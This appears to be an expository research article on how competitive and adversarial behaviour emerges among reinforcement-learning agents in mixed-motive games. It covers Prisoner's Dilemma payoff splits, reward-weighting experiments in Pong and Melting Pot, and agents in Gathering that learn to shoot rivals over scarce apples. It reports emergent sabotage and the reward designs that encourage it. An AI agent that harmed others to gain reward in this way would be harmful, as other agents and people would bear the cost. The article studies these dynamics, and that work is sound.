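# How competitive and adversarial behaviour emerges among AI agents whose interests partly conflict

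## Games in which interests partly conflict

In a mixed-motive game, the participants' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. For example, two sellers on one street compete for customers, but both earn more when the street is busy, and both lose money from a price war or from a shouting match that drives shoppers away. AI agents often face such situations. Two self-driving cars at a junction compete to go first, but a crash is bad for both. In experiments, agents in mixed-motive games have learned to compete, deceive and sabotage without any instruction to do so. The structure of the game, meaning who gains what from which combination of actions, explains a good part of this behaviour. Game theory and reinforcement learning provide the vocabulary for describing that structure.

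The term "mixed-motive game" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. He explained it with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, out of contact, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, the game is zero-sum, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to zero and one's gain is the other's loss. If both win whenever they meet, they have a pure coordination problem and their interests do not conflict. The game is mixed if both win by meeting but Holmes gets more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Schelling treated the two pure cases as the ends of a range and the mixed case as the ordinary one. "Mixed" describes the relation between the players, who are both partners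 and rivals, though each may know what he wants. Research on learning agents adopted this classification, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) still divides the field into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings. "Partly zero-sum" is a looser name for the mixed kind.

A game of pure common interest or pure conflict can easily become mixed. Schelling pointed out that a conflict enters a game between two partners with identical interests if one can threaten to spoil the joint result unless the other pays. Similarly, enemies gain a common interest when one of them can offer compensation, or threaten extra damage, to make the other yield. The classification of a game therefore depends on everything the players can do, including moves nobody considered when setting the rewards.

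### Agents that learn beside other agents

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. When several agents do this in one environment, the standard model is a Markov game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give its ingredients: a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that fixes how likely each next state is given the present state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. At every step all agents act, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. Agent i tries to maximise

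V_i = expected value of r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is its reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. A game with a single state and a single round of choices is a matrix game, because a small table of rewards describes it completely.

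The rewards depend on everyone's actions, so V_i depends on everyone's policies, and a policy can only be called best relative to the policies of the other agents. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against given policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Zhang, Yang and Başar note that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one Nash equilibrium and may have several. An equilibrium need not be good for any agent. For example, two sellers who each open at midnight because the other does may be in equilibrium even though the hours exhaust them both.

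The simplest way to train agents is independent learning, though it may not lead them to an equilibrium. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other learners as part of its environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, and stated the underlying assumption that no agent reasons about what another is learning. For example, a seller that learns this way and loses customers to a rival's discount detects only a drop in demand. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the others keep learning, whereas most guarantees for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment. Du and colleagues report that these changes hurt performance, although they also cite an argument that in larger populations they can push agents out of habits they would otherwise be stuck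 in.

Self-play is the other common method. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. It produced the programs that surpassed human experts at Go and chess. It is attractive because the opponent is always about as skilled as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the learner improves.

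Self-play also has a well-known fault. A learner that trains only to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can move from always playing rock to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against a mixture of all its earlier versions, but many of those games are against opponents too weak for it to learn from. A further refinement samples the harder opponents more often. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives one such weighting, (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against a given past version. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats half the time gets 0.25. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using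 Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past ones as notorious weaknesses of self-play.

### Competing, harming and emergence

Competitive behaviour is the pursuit of one's own reward in a way that leaves another agent worse off, while adversarial behaviour aims to make the other agent do worse. A seller who cuts his prices to win customers is competing, and his rival's loss is a by-product. A seller who blocks the rival's doorway is acting adversarially. Attributing aims to learned policies requires some care, since a neural network can act adversarially without feeling hostility. A workable test is whether the action would still benefit the agent if it left the other agent unharmed. Lower prices would attract customers even without a rival, but blocking the doorway of an empty shop would gain the seller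 nothing. The distinction loses most of its use in strictly zero-sum games, where any gain for one agent is by definition a loss for the other.

Leibo and colleagues built a small game called Gathering in which observers can see the difference between competitive and adversarial behaviour. Two agents collect apples, and each apple gives a reward of 1. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but a hit gives no reward. Taking an apple before the other agent reaches it is competitive. Firing the beam is adversarial, and its only benefit is that the agent can then collect apples without competition. In experiments on scarcity, some agents learned to fire. This behaviour is emergent because they learned it as a way to collect more apples, without any direct reward for firing.

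Some authors use "emergence" in a stronger sense. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) concentrates on systems with many kinds of feedback, whose behaviour it regards as unpredictable, and formalises the safety question as a yes-or-no test of whether everything the system does conforms to a specification. Unpredictability should be treated as a separate claim, however, since anyone who studied the rules of Gathering for ten minutes could guess that an agent might benefit from removing the other.

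### Splitting a reward into a common and an opposed part

For two players there is a simple way to make "partly common and partly opposed" exact. Call the players' rewards r1 and r2, and define

c = (r1 + r2)/2 and d = (r1 − r2)/2.

The rewards in a two-player game can be written as r1 = c + d and r2 = c − d, where c is the common part and d is the opposed part. Raising c helps both players equally, while any change in d helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other, so d by itself is a zero-sum game. Each game has exactly one such split, because solving the two equations gives c = (r1 + r2)/2 and d = (r1 − r2)/2.

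Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate partly conflicting interests with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each morning, both vendors choose between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and if they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there, earning $300 and $100, and neither serves the airport. If vendor 2 had gone to the airport instead, they would have earned $600 and $80, for a total of $680 rather than $400.

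Splitting the payoffs into common and opposed parts shows why vendor 2 does not go to the airport. If he moves from the airport to the beach, where vendor 1 already stands, the common part falls by $140, from $340 to $200, but the opposed part, seen from his side, rises by $160, from −$260 to −$100. He gains $20, and vendor 1 loses $300. Kalai and Kalai wanted to find a fair settlement rather than predict what the vendors would do. They let the vendors sign a binding agreement under which vendor 2 goes to the airport and vendor 1 pays him $160, leaving vendor 1 with $440 and vendor 2 with $240. Without such a contract, which learning agents usually lack, vendor 2 chooses the beach because he earns $20 more there.

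The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In a common version of its payoffs the split looks like this:

| Player 1, player 2 | Rewards | Common part c | Opposed part d |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 2 | −2 |
| defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 2 | +2 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

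If player 2 cooperates, player 1's switch from cooperation to defection lowers the common part of player 1's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the opposed part from 0 to 2. If player 2 defects, the same switch lowers the common part from 2 to 1 and raises the opposed part from −2 to 0. In both cases player 1 loses 1 from the common part and gains 2 from the opposed part, so defecting raises its payoff by 1. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

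The margin of 1 is a poor guide to how much the players lose between them. The survey of self-play by Zhang and colleagues uses the game's original story of two suspects under questioning. Each gets two years in jail if both stick to a lie and seven if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets one year and the other gets eight. Confessing adds 2.5 years to a suspect's sentence through the common part of the game and removes 3.5 through the opposed part. Confessing is again better by 1, but if both suspects confess, each serves five more years than if both had lied.

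An agent that cared somewhat about the other's reward would weigh the zero-sum and identical-reward parts of the game differently, and at some weight its choice would change. The same split helps describe how agents learn. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) tracks how the volume of a small cloud of starting points changes as two learners adjust their strategies. The quantity that governs this change is never negative in a zero-sum game and never positive in a game of identical rewards. In a mixed game, it is the sum of the contributions from the two parts. When one part is small, the game behaves much like the other part alone.

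### Greed and fear

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a wider family, the social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted or afraid into defecting although all prefer mutual cooperation. Four letters describe a symmetric game of this kind. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

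1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the victim of a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Greed and fear here refer to inequalities between payoffs, regardless of what goes on inside the agent. A game has greed if defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when the partner cooperates, and fear if it does so when the partner defects. The other standard games each have only one of the two. Chicken has greed: two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both crash. The Stag Hunt has fear: two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. The lower two rows of the table show how switching to defection changes a player's payoff, first through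 the common part, then through the opposed part, then in total.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Switch against a cooperator | −1 + 2 = +1 | −0.5 + 1.5 = +1 | −2.5 + 1.5 = −1 |
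| Switch against a defector | −1 + 2 = +1 | −2.5 + 1.5 = −1 | −0.5 + 1.5 = +1 |

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, defecting raises the opposed part of a player's payoff by 1.5 whatever the other player does. The games differ in when defecting lowers the common part most. In Chicken, this happens against a defector, because two defectors crash, so only greed gives a player reason to defect. In the Stag Hunt, it happens against a cooperator, because a stag is at stake, so only fear does. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. In general, defecting raises the opposed part by (T − S)/2 and lowers the common part by R − (T + S)/2 against a cooperator and by (T + S)/2 − P against a defector. The gain therefore exceeds the loss against a cooperator exactly when T > R (greed), and against a defector exactly when P > S (fear). The third condition requires that the common part fall when one player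 abandons mutual cooperation.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. Chicken has three: two in which one player defects and the other gives way, and one in which both toss a coin. The Stag Hunt also has three, in which both hunters go for the stag, both go for the hare, or both toss a coin. A hunter does better to go for the stag only if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Reassuring players that their partner will cooperate can therefore help when they would defect out of fear, as in the Stag Hunt, but it makes matters worse when they would defect out of greed, as in Chicken, because they gain most by defecting against a partner who is certain to cooperate.

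In a game that lasts many steps, no single action counts as "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues apply the four conditions to the average rewards of whole policies. They use this approach in their experiments on scarce resources.

### Where "partly zero-sum" misleads

Multiplying one player's rewards by three doesn't change that player's best responses, since every option grows by the same factor, but it does change the split between the common and opposed parts of the game. In the hot-dog vendor example, Vendor 2's move to the beach loses him 140 through the common part and gains him 160 through the opposed part when payoffs are measured in dollars. When they are measured in customers, the figures are 40 and 60. He goes to the beach in both cases, but the ratio of conflict to common interest is about 1.1 in dollars and 1.5 in customers. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem because their players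 deal in money, and a dollar is worth the same to each player. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), their longer paper, states that assumption explicitly. Among artificial agents, the split is most reliable where the same reward rule applies to both, such as one point per apple. Reward scale also affects training somewhat, because a learning algorithm with a fixed step size takes larger steps when the rewards are larger.

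A game in which interests seem to partly conflict can be equivalent to a zero-sum game. Rescaling a player's rewards does not change which choice is best for it, and neither does adding a bonus that depends only on what the other player does, because the player cannot affect that bonus. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) gives a method for finding an equivalent zero-sum game from a table of rewards, if one exists. One exists for the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where each player gets 1 for its own defection plus 3 if the other cooperates. If the 3 for the other's cooperation is replaced with a loss of 1 for the other's defection, both players get 0 when their choices match, and otherwise the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 1. This new game is zero-sum, yet a player who meets a stranger once would choose exactly as before. The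 players in the original game still have a common interest, but it lies entirely in what each does for the other, and it starts to matter once they can respond to each other's moves or make a deal.

In a zero-sum game with three or more players, some players can still have interests in common. Suppose three sellers share a fixed amount of trade, and two of them join forces to take customers from the third, so that their rewards go from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, −2. The sum is still zero, but the common part of the two allies' rewards has risen from 0 to 1. Schelling described a more extreme case, an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three played a zero-sum game against each other. All six players sat in separate places and shared a single telephone line, so teammates could talk only where the other team could hear them. The teams' interests were completely opposed,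 while teammates had only to coordinate with each other. These teams were fixed in advance, whereas competitors who form alliances can choose and drop their partners. Three players make three pairs, each with its own common and opposed parts, and the player outside a pair can change both.

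## How the share of conflict in the reward changes behaviour

If two agents' conflict lies in their rewards, changing only the rewards, not the rules, should change how they behave. A simple test is to start with fully opposed rewards, replace them step by step with common ones, and train agents at every step. In practice, the agents' behaviour stays much the same over some ranges of the reward mix and changes abruptly over others, rather than shifting smoothly from competing to helping. For small games, a short calculation shows where the change should occur.

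### Pong with an adjustable reward

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early version of this test with the video game Pong, in which two players move paddles on either side of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the screen image and estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. The two networks learned independently. A player that missed the ball always received −1, while the researchers varied the scorer's reward, ρ, from +1, as in ordinary Pong, down to −1, where both players lose a point whenever either misses.

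The scorer's reward is c + d and the other player's is c − d, so each point has a common part of (ρ − 1)/2 and an opposed part of (ρ + 1)/2, which the scorer gains and the other player loses. At ρ = 1 the common part is zero and the game is zero-sum. At ρ = −1 the opposed part is zero and the players' interests are identical. The agents trained for 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps at each value of ρ and then played ten test games, with these average results:

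| Scorer's reward ρ | Common part | Opposed part | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | ±0.875 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | ±0.75 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | ±0.625 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | −0.5 | ±0.5 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | −0.625 | ±0.375 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
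| −0.5 | −0.75 | ±0.25 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −0.875 | ±0.125 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rally length changes unevenly as ρ falls in equal steps. Rallies average about seven hits while ρ falls from 1 to 0.5, shorten to between four and five at 0.25 and 0, and lengthen slowly to 6 at −0.5. At −0.75 the average jumps to more than 400. The averages at −0.75 and −1 have very large spreads, of about 535 and 543 hits, because in some rallies the agents kept the ball going almost indefinitely. They did this by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball straight across. The edge also limited the effect of their occasional random moves, since a paddle there can only move down.

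Rallies are longer when rewards are fully competitive or fully common than in between, for different reasons. In ordinary Pong, which is fully competitive, the difference between winning and losing a point is 2, so each agent has a strong reason to reach the ball and to make it hard for the other to return, and the ball often comes off the walls at an angle. With fully common rewards, neither agent gains from a difficult shot, and wall-bounces almost disappear. At ρ = 0, the difference between winning and losing is only 1, and the common interest in a long rally is still fairly weak. This may be why rallies are shortest there, though Tampuu and colleagues don't test that explanation. Rally length is a poor measure of cooperation, because it would rank ordinary Pong as more cooperative than the version with ρ = 0.

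The time agents take to serve follows the rewards more closely. After each point, the agent that scored has to press a button to put the ball back into play. If it never chooses to, its random moves restart the game after slightly more than 400 frames on average. Agents trained with ρ at or below zero took about that long or longer, so they had learned not to serve, because a new point could bring them a penalty but no positive reward.

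The rewards alone do not explain why the agents served so readily when ρ was between 0 and 1. An agent that serves and wins the point with probability p can expect a reward of pρ − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5, it would have to win more than two points in three. Equally skilled players should therefore expect to lose reward by playing on at any ρ below 1, yet the agents served quickly at 0.75 and 0.5. A likely cause is that this learning method is known to overestimate future rewards. Tampuu and colleagues report that both agents in the zero-sum game usually expected a future reward near +0.5, although a realistic estimate for equal players is around zero. They suggest that more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ. Each average also comes from only ten test games, so the spread shows how much games varied but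 little about how a second training run would have turned out.

### A weight on the other agent's reward

The same range of interests can come from the agent's side. Suppose agent i receives r_i from the game but learns to maximise

u_i = r_i + w·r_j

where w is the weight on the other's reward. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1 it values the other's reward as much as its own, and at negative w it gains when the other loses. Substituting the common and opposed parts gives

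u_i = (1 + w)·c + (1 − w)·d

with d measured from agent i's side. Raising w makes the common part count for more and the opposed part for less. At w = 1 only the common part remains, and at w = −1 only the opposed part does.

The Pong experiment fits this formula. In a version of Pong where a player gets −1 for missing the ball and 0 for scoring, putting weight w on the other player's reward leaves the player that misses with −1 and gives the scorer −w. The scorer's reward, ρ, is therefore −w. Tampuu and colleagues in effect varied w from −1 to +1, and rallies were shortest at w = 0, where the agents were purely selfish.

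An action that raises an agent's payoff by g and lowers the other agent's by l is worth taking when g exceeds w·l, so the threshold is w = g/l. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, switching to defection raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, whatever the other does. Cooperation therefore becomes dominant, meaning better against either choice, once w exceeds 1/3. The split gives the same threshold, because defecting changes u_i by −1·(1 + w) + 2·(1 − w) = 1 − 3w, which is negative when w is above 1/3.

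In the Stag Hunt, deserting a partner who goes for the stag lowers the deserter's reward by 1 and the partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile only if w is below −1/4, where mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If the partner goes for the hare, going for the stag lowers the hunter's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 1/2. Chicken has the same two thresholds, but behaviour between them is different.

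| Game | Low weight | Middle range | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | below 1/3: both defect | none | above 1/3: both cooperate |
| Chicken | below −1/4: both defect | one defects, the other gives way | above 1/2: both cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | below −1/4: both defect | both cooperate or both defect | above 1/2: both cooperate |

In the middle range of the Stag Hunt, the outcome depends on what the hunters have learned about each other as well as on the weight w. At the same weight, two hunters who have learned to distrust each other can keep chasing hares while another pair hunts stags. Gradually increasing w may have no effect until it reaches 1/2.

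Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, derive the upper tipping points in another form. Their players sign a contract to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. With two players, this is equivalent to each putting a weight of (1 − s)/s on the other's reward. The largest share that still resolves the dilemma is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in Chicken and the Stag Hunt, which correspond to weights of 1/3 and 1/2. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the others, players can keep only 3/5, although the weight on each other player is still 1/3. Members of a larger group may therefore have to give away more of their rewards to keep the same weight on each other. Targeted transfers can avoid this. If each player's cooperation helps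 only one neighbour, everyone can keep 3/4 by giving the rest to the player who helps them.

The tipping point differs between versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version with two suspects, confessing takes one year off a suspect's own sentence and adds six to the other's, so a weight above 1/6 is enough to keep both silent. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an agent that defects gains 1 and the other loses 2, so the weight has to exceed 1/2. The tipping point also depends on the units in which rewards are measured. For the second hot-dog vendor's move to the beach, it is 20/300, or 1/15, in dollars but 20/100, or 1/5, in customers.

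Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number does not change the tipping point, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion. A fixed bonus for cooperation, however, must grow with the payoffs to remain effective. Altmann and colleagues discuss a method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a set value. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1, and multiplying the payoffs by ten would raise that minimum to 10. They also tested a method in which agents learn what incentives to offer. Cooperation was high with the original payoffs but much lower after the payoffs changed, although both greed and fear were still present. Their own method, which bases incentives on differences between the agents' rewards, maintained cooperation with both sets of payoffs.

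### Paying agents for being ahead

A designer can create a negative weight without intending to. If an agent's reward is its lead over a rival, r_i − r_j, then w is −1 and the part of the reward common to both agents cancels out. A seller paid this way gains only when its lead over the other stall grows, so a busier street that helps both stalls equally makes no difference to it.

Even a partial bonus has this effect. Suppose an agent receives its own score plus b times its lead:

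r_i + b·(r_i − r_j) = (1 + b)·r_i − b·r_j

Dividing the reward by 1 + b doesn't change the agent's choices and gives w = −b/(1 + b). A bonus of a third of the lead gives w = −1/4, the point at which mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt breaks down. With any larger bonus, a hunter will desert a willing partner, giving up 1 point because the partner loses 4.

Negative weights on other agents' rewards also make adversarial behaviour easier to explain. In the apple-collecting game Gathering, a selfish agent gains from firing at the other agent only when apples are scarce. An agent rewarded for its lead over the other would have a reason to fire even when apples were plentiful, since every apple the other fails to collect improves its reward.

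In larger groups, behaviour depends on how scores are compared. An agent that receives the difference between its score and the average of the others has a weight of −1/(n − 1) on each of them. In a group of 101, knocking one point off a single rival gains the agent only a hundredth of a point, so sabotage is worthwhile only if it lowers the agent's own score by less than that. Ranking concentrates the conflict on fewer rivals. If only first place wins a prize, an agent in second place benefits from harming the leader but not from harming whoever is last. Under a ranking, w is strongly negative towards close competitors and near zero towards the rest, so rivalry should be fiercest between agents with similar scores.

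### Agents with built-in social preferences

Researchers have borrowed such weights from social psychology, where how much a person values others' outcomes relative to their own is called social value orientation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) writes it as α times one's own reward plus β times the other's, which is equivalent to w = β/α. It also adds a preference for fairness to help agents escape social dilemmas.

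Reinforcement learning research usually expresses the orientation as an angle. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach. An agent that collects all the reward is at 0 degrees, and one that earns as much as the average of the others is at 45. Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty for departing from it. Unlike a constant w, this penalty can push an agent to help or harm the others depending on how its reward compares with theirs. If the target is 45 degrees, an agent that has fallen behind can reduce its penalty by lowering the others' rewards, as if its w were negative, while an agent that is ahead can reduce it by helping them. According to Willis and colleagues, McKee's group found some evidence that populations with mixed preferences achieved more equal rewards than uniform ones.

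*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) distinguishes this penalty from a simpler projection, in which the agent maximises its own reward times the cosine of the angle plus the others' average reward times the sine. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also combines an agent's own reward with the others' average, and gives agents different angles to produce a variety of policies. For two agents, the projection is equivalent to setting w = tan θ. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma above becomes dominant at about 18 degrees, well below the 45 degrees at which an agent values both rewards equally.

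OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, to play the video game Dota 2. A setting called team spirit controlled how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average score rather than its own, and OpenAI raised it during training. With team spirit at one half, each teammate's score counted one-sixth as much as the agent's own. Rewards between the two teams remained opposed, so an agent's reward rose with its teammates' scores and fell with its opponents'.

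### Do learning agents change where the calculation says?

The derivations assume that agents find their best response, but learning agents may not, and in long games nobody can compute the tipping point exactly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the tipping point in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents on their own rewards alone, which usually left the agents with selfish habits, and then had them share more and more of their rewards as training continued. The researchers ran each setting five times in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments.

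In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from shared patches. The apples grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on each other agent's reward, the group collected 208 apples on average. It collected 295 with a weight of 1/3 and 540 with a weight of 0.4, and larger weights brought no improvement. This looks like a tipping point between 1/3 and 0.4.

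Results in Clean Up changed more gradually. Apples grow there only if agents clean a river, and the total rose from 3,646 to 4,173 and then 4,613 as the weight went from 1/3 to 0.4 and 0.5. At first, three of the seven agents in one recorded run cleaned until apples appeared, then left to pick them. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' harvest.

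The agents' earlier training also mattered. Agents that had learned each game alone, and so had never competed, reached cooperation even at a weight slightly below the measured threshold, though more slowly. This would be expected from the Stag Hunt, where any weight in the middle range supports either outcome. The measured thresholds are best read as the weight needed to pull agents out of an established conflict, and preventing conflict may take a lower weight.

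In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, a threshold derived only from immediate rewards is misleading. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater 1, and eating a green one gives all five agents 0.4 each. If an agent gives each other agent's reward a weight of w, green is worth 0.4 + 1.6w to it, so it should choose green when w exceeds 0.375. But Willis and colleagues found that sharing rewards didn't help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones and letting the others follow. Agents trained with a gradually growing group learned this. Agents trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, which looked like the result of conflicting interests but was due to poor learning.

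Too much sharing can also make agents do worse. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, points out that a fully common reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, and lets it benefit from others' work without contributing. In all of its environments, though, agents needed some exchange of rewards to do well. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents trained at the measured threshold did best, ahead of those with a fully common reward.

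*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers twenty environments in which the weight each agent puts on a partner's payoff can be set between 0 and 1 and can differ between partners. In its model of the joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories. Pant and Yu state the same condition as above, that an agent still benefits from harming a partner when its gain is greater than the partner's weighted loss. Their main experiments compare only three settings (no weight, the weights chosen for each environment, and a fully common reward), which are too few to locate a tipping point.

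The effects Pant and Yu found depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Between the first two settings, the best type of algorithm changed in 11 of the 20 environments. In a model of the Apache software project, three related algorithms broke down numerically in every run when the reward included partners' payoffs, but learned successfully in 35 of 39 runs when it didn't. Pant and Yu list the coupling of the payoffs, the greater variance and the size of the rewards as possible causes, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

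They also report that the weighted payoffs account for a median of between 24 and 60 per cent of an agent's return, depending on the type of environment. This is limited evidence of a change in behaviour, because the weights add to the return even when agents act as they did before. If two agents each earn 100 before and after the change and the weight is 0.5, each now records 150, and a third of that return comes from the weights.

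A smaller experiment by Pant and Yu comes closer to testing conflict on a continuous scale. They had the agents in the Samsung–Sony model also choose how much of the jointly created value to appropriate, from 0 to 1, and varied how much of it an appropriator could capture. Under the mildest penalty for appropriation, one algorithm settled at about 0.06 when the capture rate was 0.2 and at about 0.42, seven times as much, when the rate was 0.4. A second algorithm appropriated nothing at most settings, which Pant and Yu attribute to a failure to explore.

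The experiments support the existence of a threshold more strongly than any particular value for it. They barely test negative weights. Coopetition-Gym excludes them, and the standard version has no action for sabotage. Pong includes them, but it has no outcome like the joint stag hunt that a slightly negative weight could destroy. The tipping point at −1/4 has therefore been calculated but not tested.

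## Fighting over scarce resources

Selfish agents learn to attack a rival that competes with them for something scarce, even though they gain nothing directly from harming it. They benefit afterwards by collecting apples that the absent rival would otherwise have taken. The strength of this motive depends on how scarce the apples are, how long the rival stays away and how hard the rival is to hit.

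### When removing a rival pays

Leibo and colleagues trained two independently learning deep Q-networks to play Gathering, varying how long an apple took to reappear after an agent picked it and how long a rival hit by the beam stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, they counted how often agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

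A simple model illustrates the motive, though it is not fitted to the Gathering data. Suppose that s apples appear per step, that an agent can gather at most g per step, and that two agents share the supply evenly. Each agent gathers min(g, s/2) while both are present, and a lone agent gathers min(g, s). Removing the rival for N steps therefore gains

N·[min(g, s) − min(g, s/2)]

apples. With g = 0.2 and N = 25, the gain changes with the supply as follows. The last column shows how long an agent can spend chasing and aiming before the attack costs more than it brings in, if it gathers nothing in the meantime.

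| Apples per step | Gathered with the rival present | Gathered alone | Gain from one removal | Longest aiming time that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.25 apples | 25 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 apples | 25 steps |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.25 apples | 8 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |

At 0.4 apples per step, both agents can gather at full speed, so removing the rival gains nothing. When apples are very scarce, removing the rival gains fewer apples, but stopping to aim also loses the agent fewer, so fighting is still worthwhile. Doubling the length of the removal doubles both the gain and the time an agent can spend removing its rival without a net loss.

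The experiment showed a similar limit, as agents did not learn to attack where apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them. This held even for agents with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, although these agents generally fired more readily. Patience matters because the extra apples arrive after the shot. In the model, the gain of 2.5 apples is worth about 2.2 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.9 at 0.9.

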